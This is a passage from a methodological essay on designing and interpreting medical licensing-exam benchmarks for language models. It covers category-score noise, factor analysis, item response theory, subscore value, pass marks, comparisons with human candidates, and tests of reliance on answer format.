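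Chance also makes a model look stronger in some categories than in others, even when its true accuracy is the same in all of them. If that accuracy is 84% in each of 11 categories, the model's best and worst scores will differ by about 20 percentage points on average with 31 questions per category, and by about 12 with 100.

Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If one model gets 29 of the 31 right and the other gets 26, the ten-point gap may come from four questions that only the first model got right and one that only the second did. If the two were equally good, each of those five questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 38% of the time.

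### What factor analysis looks for

Factor analysis is a way to find the smallest number of underlying abilities, or factors, that could account for the correlations between scores across many test-takers. It models each score as a factor multiplied by a number, called the loading, plus a remainder specific to that score. With a single factor and standardized scores, a score's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two scores should equal the product of their loadings.

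Suppose diagnosis and treatment each have a loading of 0.9 on a single factor, and ethics and communication each have a loading of 0.8. Diagnosis and treatment should then correlate at 0.81, diagnosis and ethics at 0.72, and ethics and communication at 0.64. If ethics and communication actually correlate at 0.85, they share something that the single factor misses, so the researcher tries adding a second. Parallel analysis, a common way to decide when to stop adding factors, keeps only those that account for more variation than factors found in random data of the same size.

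If models' diagnosis scores correlate as strongly with their ethics scores as with their scores on a second set of diagnosis questions, the scores give no evidence that "diagnosis" is a separate ability. The diagnosis category then lacks what *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) calls discriminant validity.

Researchers have to name each factor themselves, and they may choose the wrong name. As *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out, formatting quirks and contamination can also shape the pattern of answers. If half the questions in a benchmark had leaked into some models' training data, those questions might form a factor that has nothing to do with medicine.

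### Evidence for one general factor

Work on general benchmarks gives a designer little reason to expect many separate abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. An earlier analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), attributed 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests to a general factor. But one factor did not fit the 2023 data well, so the final model included a second, weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

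Not all results have been so uniform. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) is an early analysis of only 29 models. According to Kearns, it found three factors, labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but its statistical fit was below the level social scientists usually accept.

In Kearns's own data, 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it tracked the models' size. People have nothing like a parameter count, which can be looked up and predicts most of a model's test scores, so a factor that would suggest general intelligence in people may largely reflect scale in models. Kearns reports that including size in the statistical model removes the dominant factor and leaves two large ones, with 41% and 36%. But much the same split (41% and 37%) appeared without size, once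 the scores had been transformed to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near 100%. The transformation therefore seems to explain most of the change. A claim that models have one ability, or five, may depend on statistical choices like this one.

None of these analyses used the categories of a medical exam, but scores on those categories would probably be highly correlated too. When a group of models runs from very small to very large, almost any two scores will be highly correlated, because the large models are better at nearly everything. Questions from a single exam also have more in common than the benchmarks in these studies, since they share a format and often authors. Even among human candidates, diagnosis and management scores were strongly correlated in the Canadian exam.

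### The two-parameter model

Item response theory works with single questions and estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The parameter a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

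For a model with θ = 1 and a question with a = 1.5, the probability of a correct answer is 0.82 if the difficulty is 0, and 0.18 if it is 2. If a were only 0.3, the two probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.43, and the answers would be weak evidence of the model's ability. Stronger models tend to get a question with a negative a wrong, which is a good reason to check its answer key.

The formula doesn't account for guessing, so a weak model's probability of answering correctly can fall towards zero, even though a blind guess among five options succeeds 20% of the time. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability. Setting this minimum to 0.2 raises the probability of a correct answer to the harder question from 0.18 to 0.35.

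Researchers usually set the scale so that the tested models have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A θ of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the average of the tested models, and the same model will get a higher θ if the researchers add a dozen weak models. A question's difficulty is also measured relative to the models in the study, so a question that is hard for them may not be hard for people.

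*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) shows that a model's ability estimate depends on its correct answers, weighted by each question's discrimination but not its difficulty. When all models answer the same questions, a model therefore gets no extra credit for answering hard ones correctly unless those questions also discriminate well.

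### How many models the method needs

Testing organizations estimate these parameters from large samples of candidates, while benchmark designers have only tens or hundreds of models. Takayama and Shimizu find in simulations that halving the error in a question's parameters takes four times as many models. Asking a model the same question again reduces the noise in its answers but does not add another test-taker.

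*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which compared estimates from 50 to 140 models, describes two ways in which estimates from a small group of models become unreliable. A question's estimated difficulty grows towards infinity if nearly every model misses it, and so does its estimated discrimination if the question happens to separate the stronger half of the models perfectly from the weaker half.

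Adding more models does not help if the questions in a category have little in common. Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU, a general benchmark with 57 subjects, using about 6,500 model entries, most of them from an archived leaderboard. In high school psychology, the strongest component of the answers accounted for 64% of the variation, more than 12 times as much as the next one. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26%, less than twice as much as the next, and 46 of the 100 questions had a discrimination of zero. The algebra questions plainly belong to one subject, but they were hard for these models, and a score made up largely of guesses is a poor measure of ability. Scores in a medical category are also a poor measure when nearly every model answers correctly, as is now common, because they barely differ between models.

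### MEDIRT

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to medical questions in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, using a framework they call MEDIRT. They pooled 7,906 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA, used OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b to sort them into 11 topics from the Step 1 outline, and drew 100 questions for each topic. They took only the list of topics from the USMLE, and about half of the selected questions (544) come from the Indian entrance exams in MedMCQA. The pool had only 109 questions on communication.

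The first version of the study tested 80 language models on all 1,100 questions and fitted a separate two-parameter model to each topic. The revised version uses 71 language models and first drops questions with a loading below 0.30. This leaves 645 questions, with only 31 of the original 100 on communication and an average of 61 on each of the other topics.

The fitted models then predicted answers that the team had held back, and were right 83.3% of the time. The study does not give a baseline for this figure based on plain accuracy. Judging by the spread of difficulty in the first version, predicting whatever most language models did on each question would be right about three times in four. The method does better than that, but the relevant baseline here is a prediction from each language model's total score.

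Luo and colleagues emphasize that the topic profiles are uneven. In the first version, GPT-5 led in 8 of the 11 topics, while Claude 3 Opus ranked first in communication despite being 23rd overall. The table gives that version's ability estimates, all since superseded, for some models, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Overall rank | Communication | Average of the other ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
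| Claude 3 Opus | 23 | 1.80 (0.35) | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 | 12 | 1.69 (0.33) | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 1.66 (0.32) | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1.31 (0.28) | 2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.87 (0.26) | 2.03 |

Claude 3 Opus ranks first, but its lead over GPT-5 is 0.49 with a standard error of about 0.44, so chance could easily account for it. The differences within each model are stronger evidence that the communication questions are distinct from the rest. GPT-5's communication estimate is 1.2 below its average in the other categories, about four times the standard error, and Claude 3 Opus's is 1.4 above its own average. The communication questions may differ because they measure skill with patients or because their answer keys are more debatable. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, since 69 of the 100 questions later failed the screening.

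The paper's explanation for why models rank differently by ability and by accuracy is doubtful. GPT-4o was seventh by accuracy and sixth by ability, and the paper's explanation is that it did better on difficult questions. This doesn't follow, because within a topic the two-parameter model weights answers by discrimination rather than difficulty.

Luo and colleagues also compared their ability estimates with outside benchmarks. The rank correlations with preference rankings, which order models by the answers people liked better, were between 0.48 and 0.59. The correlation with a test of summarizing clinical notes was −0.28, but it was based on 14 models and was not statistically significant. The ability estimates agreed with the outside benchmarks somewhat better than plain accuracy did, but none of these gains was significant on its own. This evidence suggests that a designer who finds item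 response theory too laborious would lose little by reporting accuracy instead, when every model has answered every question.

### What MEDIRT leaves untested

Seventy-one models is a small sample for factor analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats 100 as the minimum, and each MEDIRT topic began with more questions than models. The small sample affected the difficulty estimates in the first version, which have an average of 9.5 and a median of −0.46 on a scale where no model's ability was much above 3. A few questions that almost no model answered correctly must have pulled the average up.

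The number of independent test-takers is smaller still, because many of the models are related. GLM 4 32B is listed twice, under two vendors, with overall abilities of 0.419 and 0.413. Takayama and Shimizu warn that such relationships violate the independence their error estimates assume, and models derived from Mistral's formed a visible group in their data. The 12-test study cut its list from 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing near-duplicates. A designer can do the same, or recalculate the results after leaving out one family at a time.

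Screening makes the categories look more coherent because it drops questions that fit poorly with the rest. The coherence of the final 31 communication questions is therefore partly a result of the selection. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the questions with one group of models and checking their coherence with another, keeping models from the same family in the same group. The 31 questions may also cover much less of the topic than the original 100.

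Part of the general ability may be skill at following the answer format rather than medical knowledge. MEDIRT told the models to reply with a single letter and marked any other reply as wrong. One small model scored 14.8%, probably worse than random guessing, so it must have lost marks for the form of its answers. A model that often breaks the format loses marks in all 11 topics, which makes the topics correlate more strongly.

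The design's main assumption is that the topics are separate. Each topic has its own statistical model, and the procedure doesn't test whether 11 abilities explain the answers better than one. The team did try a single model with several abilities, but the estimates were unstable, which they link to high correlations between the abilities. This is weak evidence that most of the topics measure nearly the same thing.

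### When a category score is worth reporting

In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) proposed that a subscore on a human exam is worth reporting only if it predicts the test-taker's true score in that category more accurately than the total score does. The true score is what the test-taker would average over endless sets of similar questions.

The total score can predict cardiology ability better than the cardiology score does if cardiology ability and general ability are nearly the same. This is because the total is based on many more questions and so contains less noise.

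Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, reduced the rule to a calculation that a designer can do by hand:

value added = 1.15 + 0.51 × r₁ − 0.67 × r₂

Here r₁ is the subscore's reliability, the share of the variation between test-takers that is not noise, and r₂ is its correlation with the score on the rest of the test, corrected for the noise in both. A result above 1 favours reporting the subscore. The paper's example is an exam for doctors in residency with six subscores, only two of which were clearly above 1. One subscore had a reliability of 0.86 and a corrected correlation of only 0.41, which gives 1.3. Another had 0.73 and 0.97, which gives 0.9, so the total score is a better guide to a resident's ability in that area than the subscore is.

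The first version of MEDIRT published enough figures to try the equation on models. For communication, the reliability is 0.94 and the corrected correlation with the average of the other ten topics is about 0.86:

1.15 + 0.51 × 0.94 − 0.67 × 0.86 = 1.05

For cardiology, the reliability is the same but the correlation is close to 1, so the result is 0.96. A separate score is narrowly justified for communication but not for cardiology. The equation comes from simulations of human exams, so results this close to 1 are only a guide.

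Reliability also depends on which models are tested. The figure of 0.94 is for a group ranging from models that could barely follow the instructions to GPT-5. For the ten best models alone, the same formula gives a communication reliability of about 0.4, because their scores differ much less while the noise stays the same. A hospital choosing between leading models should ask for the reliability within that top group.

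If categories fail the rule, the designer can merge them, and organ systems are obvious candidates. Haberman also considered estimates that combine the subscore with the total, which move an erratic category score towards the value predicted from the rest of the test. To let others run these checks, the designer should publish every model's answer to every question, as far as copyright and the need to keep questions secret allow.

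Category scores can also reveal a weakness that all models share, which the rule doesn't cover. Correlations can't detect such a weakness because they only describe how models differ from each other. If every model scored 20 points lower on ethics than on diagnosis, the two scores could correlate perfectly and the gap would still be worth knowing about. Item response theory can't settle whether such a gap is real when each category has its own scale with the average model at zero, because the average model is then equally able in every category by definition. Luo and colleagues call communication universally challenging even after adjustment for difficulty, but scales of this kind can't show that. The ethics questions might be harder, and the most direct way to find out is to see how human candidates did on them.

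## Comparing models with the pass mark and human candidates

If this year's exam candidates score lower than last year's, they may know less, or the questions may be harder. Benchmark designers have the same problem when they compare models. Exam bodies deal with it by deciding how much a candidate must know to pass, then adjusting the number of correct answers required whenever the questions change. A benchmark designer who borrows the questions has to repeat both steps.

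### How experts set a pass mark

The usual method of setting a pass mark is named after the psychologist William Angoff. Experts imagine a borderline candidate, who only just deserves to pass, and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. Suppose their average estimates for a five-question test are 90%, 75%, 60%, 50% and 35%. These add up to 3.1 correct answers, so the pass mark is 62%.

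In the modified version of the method, the experts also compare their estimates and see how real candidates did on each question. NBME uses this version for the US exam, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's blog post *How is the USMLE passing score set?* (2024). In Brazil, a committee used it to set the pass mark for the first stage of Revalida at 88 out of 150 points (59%), according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Inep estabelece 88 pontos como nota de corte do Revalida* (2025).

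The experts' figure is only a recommendation. According to USMLE, when its management committee reviewed the Step 1 pass mark and left it unchanged, it considered the advice of expert panels; surveys of licensing officials, residency directors, teachers and candidates; trends in candidates' results; and the precision of the scores. The same committee raised the Step 2 CK pass mark from 214 to 218 on 1 July 2025, according to USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025). The same score could therefore pass in June and fail in July, so anyone who compares a model with the pass mark should say when that mark took effect.

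### Why 60 points is not 60%

Equating means carrying a standard over to new questions. The simplest way to do this is to repeat some old questions in the new exam. Suppose two 100-question exams share 20 questions, and both years' candidates average 14 correct on those 20. The two groups are then about equally able. If last year's candidates averaged 56 on the other 80 questions and this year's average 52, the new exam is about four questions harder, so a pass mark of 62 should fall to about 58.

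The USMLE reports results on a three-digit scale, so a score of 218 is not a count or percentage of correct answers. The rule of thumb that US candidates need about 60% correct applies to live exams, and public practice questions may be easier or harder. If a borderline candidate would get 70% of a practice set right, a model that scores 65% on it has failed. A benchmark designer who needs a pass mark can ask a panel to apply Angoff's method to the benchmark's questions.

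For the best models this hardly matters, because a score of 95% is above any plausible pass mark. It can matter for small models, which a hospital might want to run on its own computers. For example, Inep, the agency that runs Brazil's Enamed, has fixed the exam's pass mark at 60 points, but its *Perguntas Frequentes* explains that the number of correct answers needed for 60 points varies with the difficulty of the questions and with how many remain valid after appeals. The scores come from the Rasch model, according to Cavalcante (2026). The Rasch model is simpler than the related two-parameter model because it gives every question the same discrimination.

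Da Silva and colleagues gave Enamed to 17 models, five times each. The questions must come from the first exam, in 2025. The study calls the exam ENAMED 2026, but Inep (2026) issued the notice for that year's exam only on 28 May, the day before the study appeared. Inep cancelled one of the 100 questions and later changed the key to question 77 from D to B. The published scores use the old key, and all 17 models chose B in every run, so the correction adds one correct answer to each model's score. The table shows some of the models, nearly all of them now superseded.

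| Model | Published score | With question 77 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Charcot | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| Phi-4 | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.5% | 48.5% |

Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, moves from just below 60% to just above it, but neither figure shows whether it passed, because the pass mark of 60 points may require more or less than 60% of answers to be correct. The top scorer, Charcot, is a medical system for Brazilian Portuguese from the company Voa Health. It leads GPT-5 by less than three questions, a difference that is not statistically significant.

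On eight other questions, at least three of the ten leading models chose the same answer in every run, one that differed from the answer key, and the study reports no correction to the key for those questions. One question was about a patient who had abandoned tuberculosis treatment. Seven models chose the same wrong answer, while Charcot followed the Brazilian health ministry's recommendations. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may therefore be wrong, or the models may share a gap in their knowledge of local practice.

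The study does not compare models with human candidates, and the published student results can't be used to make that comparison. According to Itabira Online, a news site, 83.1% of students at federal universities and 57.2% at for-profit private ones were proficient. These figures are the share of students who reached the standard, whereas Charcot's 97% is the share of questions it answered correctly. A fair comparison would require the average number of questions that students answered correctly.

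### Exams with more than one condition

With a single pass mark, a candidate can make up for dangerous mistakes with good answers elsewhere. Japan's medical exam limits this. MHLW's *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025), the health ministry's announcement of the February 2025 results, gives three conditions for passing:

- at least 160 of 200 points on the essential questions, where a general question is worth one point and a clinical question three
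- at least 221 of 300 points on the remaining questions, worth one point each
- no more than three prohibited choices, which are options that a doctor must never choose

The exam has 400 questions, 100 of them essential, according to M3E's *第119回医師国家試験・総評* (2025), a review by an exam-preparation company. Clinical questions in the essential part are worth three points and the others one, so half of the 100 must be clinical for the part to total 200 points. A candidate who gets 14 of those 50 clinical questions wrong and everything else right answers 96.5% of the exam correctly but fails, with 158 points on the essential part. A candidate who makes only four mistakes, all of them prohibited choices, also fails, with 99% of the exam correct.

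The threshold for the essential questions stays at about 80%, while the other threshold changes from year to year. It was 214 of 297 points in MHLW's *第116回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2022) and 230 of 300 in MHLW's *第118回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2024). M3E explains that this threshold falls in harder years. Japan's pharmacist exam has more conditions. MHLW's *第111回薬剤師国家試験合格基準及び正答について* (2026) requires a minimum total score, at most two prohibited choices, 70% on the essential questions, and at least 30% in every essential subject.

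Studies of models often report only accuracy. In a study separate from KokushiMD-10, Liu and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from two years of the Japanese exam and found accuracies from 95.6% to 97.2%. In their abstract, they break these down by question type, images and difficulty, but do not apply the three conditions for passing. The models would very probably have met the first two, because they could fail them only if their mistakes were heavily concentrated in the clinical essential questions. They may not have met the third, the limit on prohibited choices, because four such choices are enough to fail. The early study of GPT-4 that Sun and colleagues describe examined these choices, so researchers can check this condition too.

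Passing is also a modest achievement in Japan. Obunsha's *2026年 医師国家試験の合格率は91.6％！* (2026) reports that 9,139 of 9,980 candidates (91.6%) passed in February 2026. A model that only just passes would rank near the bottom tenth of candidates.

### Testing conditions to fix and report

Human candidates sit an exam once, under supervision and without a phone. Models have no standard test conditions, so the benchmark's designer has to choose a set, apply it to every model and publish it.

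| Condition | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, dates of testing, and whether through a chat website or a programming interface |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, and any limit on the length of the model's working |
| Tools | Whether the model could search the web, run code or look up documents |
| Prompt | Full wording and language |
| Images | Whether each image was supplied, described in words or withheld |
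| Runs | How many, and the range of scores |
| Marking | How refusals and unreadable answers counted, and any penalty for wrong answers |

Two of these conditions changed the results in Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, which tested seven models on the 2021 Chinese exam. All seven reached the pass mark of 360 out of 600. GPT-4o answered 75.3% of the questions correctly in Chinese and 83.5% after the team translated them into English. Because the questions were the same, exam difficulty cannot explain this gap, although it could explain gaps between different countries' exams. The team also excluded three questions that DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer, which raised its score from 95.5% to 96.0%, whereas a human candidate gets no marks for a question left blank.

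The team used the public chat websites with their default settings, which makes the results hard to reproduce. They cite an earlier score of 84.9% for GPT-4o on the Chinese exam, almost ten points above the score they measured. Without the exact versions and settings, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the questions.

Access to tools matters because exam papers and their answer keys are often online, where a model with web search could find them. Da Silva and colleagues turned off browsing. But Voa Health has not disclosed how Charcot works, so outsiders can't tell whether it retrieves text from its own document collection.

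The same study shows why one run is not enough. Even with the randomness setting at its minimum, GPT-5 scored between 91.9% and 96.0% in five runs, a difference of four questions, while Claude Opus 4.1 got the same total every time. Repeating the test reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from having only 99 questions. The published interval for Charcot, 96.4% to 97.6%, covers only the variation between runs; the margin of error from the number of questions is about three percentage points either way.

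Comparing models with human candidates needs particular care when questions include images. Diao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Large Language Models’ Performance on the Chinese Medical Licensing Examination*, converted images and tables into text, so the models, unlike the candidates, did not have to interpret images.

Marking rules affect people and models differently. *When AI models take the exam* compares five models' scores with 442 student scores on four course exams at a Spanish university. The exams deducted marks for wrong answers. The models' course averages ranged from 7.46 to 9.88, and the students' from 4.28 to 7.32. The models answered every question, whereas a penalty encourages students to leave questions blank when they are unsure. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect the students' caution.

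### Four Spanish exams, question by question

The most detailed recent comparison with human candidates comes from Spain. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) used the January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine (the MIR), nursing, psychology and pharmacy. After cancellations, 839 four-option questions remained.

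The team tested GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. It ran each once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that asked for an expert's answer, making 12 configurations. GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt scored highest, answering 795 questions correctly (94.8%), including 202 of the 203 in medicine. At low effort it scored 93.8%. Changing the prompt changed accuracy by 0.4 points on average and by at most 0.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at about 85%.

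For 828 questions, the team had both an answer from every configuration and the item facility among human candidates. Item facility is the share of candidates who answered correctly, excluding those who left the question blank. The rank correlation in the table compares the order of difficulty for people with the order for models. It would be 1 if the orders were identical and 0 if they were unrelated.

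| Exam | Questions | Candidates' average | Average of the 12 configurations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| All | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

All 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions (80.7%) correctly, and all 12 got the same ten wrong. Those 668 include 147 questions that fewer than half of the human candidates got right.

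On another set of 147 questions, which partly overlaps with the first, the option that candidates chose most often was a distractor. Only 24% of candidates' answers to these questions were correct, compared with 80% of the models' answers. When models were wrong, they chose the distractor most popular with candidates 63.7% of the time. Picking one of the three distractors at random would give 33%, but some distractors are more plausible than others, so a better comparison is the 64.9% expected if models chose among them in the same proportions as candidates. The difference between 63.7% and 64.9% is well within chance. The mistakes are therefore no evidence that models share people's misconceptions beyond finding the same options plausible, or that they go wrong in some way of their own.

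The models did worse on questions with images. In medicine, where the team supplied the images, accuracy was 89.9% on image questions and 96.6% on the rest. In nursing and pharmacy, where the models did not receive the images, the figures were 71.2% and 95.1%. Each comparison includes only 24 image questions, and the exams differ in other ways, so the gap between 89.9% and 71.2% does not measure how much seeing the images helps.

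The missing images also made the models look worse at nursing. Ten more nursing questions had images but no candidate data, so those figures exclude them. The published totals imply that GPT-5.2 at high effort got at most one of the ten right. Excluding these ten questions would raise its nursing score from 90.5% to at least 94%.

Two of the Claude models also labelled which wrong answers could harm a patient. Opus flagged 16 of 253 and Sonnet flagged 27 of 231. On the answers that both models labelled, their agreement was only 0.38 (kappa). No clinician checked these labels, so they cannot replace an official list of prohibited choices.

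García-Hidalgo and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory. They had one year's exams, one run per configuration and only summary data on candidates, and they worked out the plausibility comparison after seeing the results. Healthcademia, which funded the study, makes a chatbot that scored 80.4%. The team excluded this chatbot from the rankings and the main comparisons.

### What a correlation of 0.40 implies

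When models answer almost every question correctly, the correlation between question difficulty for models and for candidates falls, even if both find the same questions hard. The 668 questions that every configuration answered correctly are tied as the easiest for models, although candidates found some of them much harder than others. To allow for this, the team simulated models that differed from candidates only in being stronger. They based each question's difficulty on the candidates' results and gave every simulated model the same advantage, chosen to match the real models' average accuracy.

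In item response theory, such an advantage is a fixed amount added to ability. An advantage of 3, for example, raises a 50% chance of a correct answer to 95% and a 20% chance to 83%. Across 2,000 simulations, the correlation averaged 0.63 and was never as low as 0.40. The simulations also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would miss and every configuration would get right, about a third of the 147 the team found. The ceiling therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap between a correlation of 0.40 and a perfect correlation of 1.

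The remaining evidence suggests that the models are not stronger than candidates by the same amount on every question. A model that scores 85% on the MIR should not be expected to miss the same questions as a candidate who scores 85%, and a question writer can't use models to find out which questions people will find hard. In the study, every question that at least 80% of candidates answered correctly was also answered correctly by at least half of the configurations. The simulation produced the same result, so it follows from the models' high scores.

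The correlation might be low because models have a larger advantage on obscure facts, which are hard for students but appear somewhere in the training data. The withheld images may also have lowered it by making some questions hard only for models. They can't be the whole explanation, because medicine had the lowest correlation and the models received its images. The low correlation doesn't show that models and people use different abilities, that models know less medicine than candidates, or that the exams are poor tests of people.

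Candidate and model results agree more closely when averaged over many questions than on single questions. The four exams rank in the same order of difficulty for both, with medicine easiest and psychology hardest. Four exams are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how human results can help to interpret a category in which every model does badly. If candidates do badly in it too, the questions are probably harder. If candidates do as well in it as in the others, the models have a weakness of their own, or they had already seen less of its content.

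## Testing for help from the question format or prior exposure

A model may score well in a category because it has learned the medicine, because the answer options help it, or because the questions were in its training data. The score alone does not show which. A designer can learn more by changing one feature of the questions, retesting the same model and comparing the two scores. Most changes also make the questions harder or easier for any test-taker, so a lower score alone is not evidence that the model relied on the answer options or prior exposure.

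| Change | What it can reveal | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | Memory of the answer's letter, or a preference for certain positions | Very little |
| Reword the instructions | Dependence on the prompt | The marking program may fail to read some replies |
| Replace the correct option with "none of the answers is correct" | A habit of picking the most familiar option | The test-taker has to reject every other option |
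| Withhold the options | Reliance on recognizing or eliminating answers | Lucky guesses disappear, and some questions no longer have a single answer |
| Withhold the question or its image | Clues in the options or the remaining text | A correct answer no longer shows that the model understood the case |
| Use an exam newer than the training data | Prior exposure to the older questions | The new exam may be harder or easier |

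### Reordering the options and rewording the instructions

Reordering the answer options takes little effort and leaves the medicine unchanged. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) reordered the options in questions that eight models had already answered correctly. Most of the large models still chose the correct answers, but the small ones often did not, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had memorized the answers. A preference for certain letters could produce the same result. A designer can distinguish the two by putting the correct answer in each position in turn. A model that has memorized the letter will do best with the original order, while a model that favours B will do best whenever B is correct.

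The instructions can matter much more. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models the same exams under two procedures. The older one listed the letters A to E and included a sample reply, "Correct answer is B". The new one asked only for the correct answer, and the software restricted replies to valid letters. The average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. PLLuM-70B, a Polish model, rose from 39.4% to 57.1% and overtook another Polish model, Bielik-11B. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, scored about the same under both (75.8% and 75.1%).

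Lasik and colleagues attribute the low scores to the sample reply, which drew models towards the letter it contained, but this can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3.5-9B scored 2.4% on the English version of the doctors' exam with the old procedure and 78.5% with the new one, but a model that answered B every time would have scored about 20%. The marking program probably failed to find an answer in most of Qwen's replies. A designer should count unreadable replies separately and treat any score far below chance as a fault in the test.

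### Altering the questions in the Polish exams

The Polish collection has 38,431 questions, of which 6,347 are English versions of Polish ones. It includes the LEK, which medical graduates must pass to practise, and exams for dentists, specialists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. Automatic text filters found 26,077 questions that suited one of four alterations:

- **True statements:** Where the options were combinations of numbered statements, the model had to list every true statement.
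- **Several answers:** Where an option read "answers A and B are correct", the team removed it, and the model had to select every correct answer.
- **No correct answer:** The team replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct".
- **Open question:** The team removed the options, and another model judged the reply.

Qwen3.5-122B did best on the altered questions, but still lost an average of 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish, excluding the open questions. The team did not test the leading commercial models because of the cost. The table shows Qwen3.5-122B's results on the same LEK questions before and after each alteration.

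| Alteration | Polish, before | Polish, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 84.0% | 62.8% | 83.5% | 63.0% |
| Several answers | 82.5% | 55.3% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| No correct answer | 88.3% | 52.8% | 89.0% | 57.0% |

The drops are of similar size in both languages, so weak Polish explains little of them.

Some of the loss would affect any candidate, because the options reduce the number of statements a candidate has to judge. One question about the complications of chemotherapy has three statements, and its options are "1,2", "all of the above", "1,3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that statement 3 is false can rule out three options, and then only needs to judge statement 1 to choose between the other two. In the altered version, which has no options, the candidate must judge all three statements correctly. A candidate who judges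 each statement correctly 90% of the time would get about 81% of such questions right with the options (0.9 × 0.9) and 73% without them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The gap would be larger for questions with more statements.

The score fell by eight points partly because the model could no longer use the answer options to skip a statement. Human candidates use the same shortcut, which requires knowledge of the other two statements. The altered questions therefore test knowledge more strictly, but the drop does not show that the model's original score was undeserved.

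### Replacing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". After a clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, 68 questions remained. All six models tested did worse on the altered questions than on the originals. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all six models.

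Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) says the clinical reasoning required "did not change", which is only partly right. In the thyroid question from the first section, a test-taker who recognizes Graves disease only has to find it in the list. If it is missing, the test-taker must also be confident enough to reject toxic adenoma, which fits much of the case. Because the question asks for the *most likely* diagnosis, a sensible test-taker might assume that the best listed option is acceptable.

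Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, which would have been the fairest way to measure this added difficulty. Wen and colleagues expect people to cope well with such alterations, but they did not test this either. Still, DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 of the 68 altered questions correctly, so most remained answerable. The much larger drop in Llama 3.3's accuracy suggests that it often chose a familiar option instead of the correct one.

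The Polish results are the closest to a repeat of this experiment on a 2026 model, but the two studies differ in ways that affect the size of the drop. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both, and its score on the English LEK fell from 83% to 14%, a much larger drop than on MedQA. Bedi and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering, while the Polish software accepted only a letter. The Polish team also chose its questions with text filters, whereas a clinician reviewed the altered MedQA questions and rejected a third of them. If a similar share of the altered Polish questions were faulty, they would account for some of the drop. Qwen3.5-122B might do considerably better if it could reason before answering and the questions had been checked.

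A model could also score 100% on this test by always choosing "none of the answers is correct", because that was the right answer to every altered question. MediPhi, a small medical model, improved from 33% to 61% on the Polish LEK when this option replaced the correct answers, but fell from 63% to 20% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues concluded that it favoured the option in Polish. The designer should also include questions where the option replaces a distractor and is therefore wrong.

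### Taking the options away

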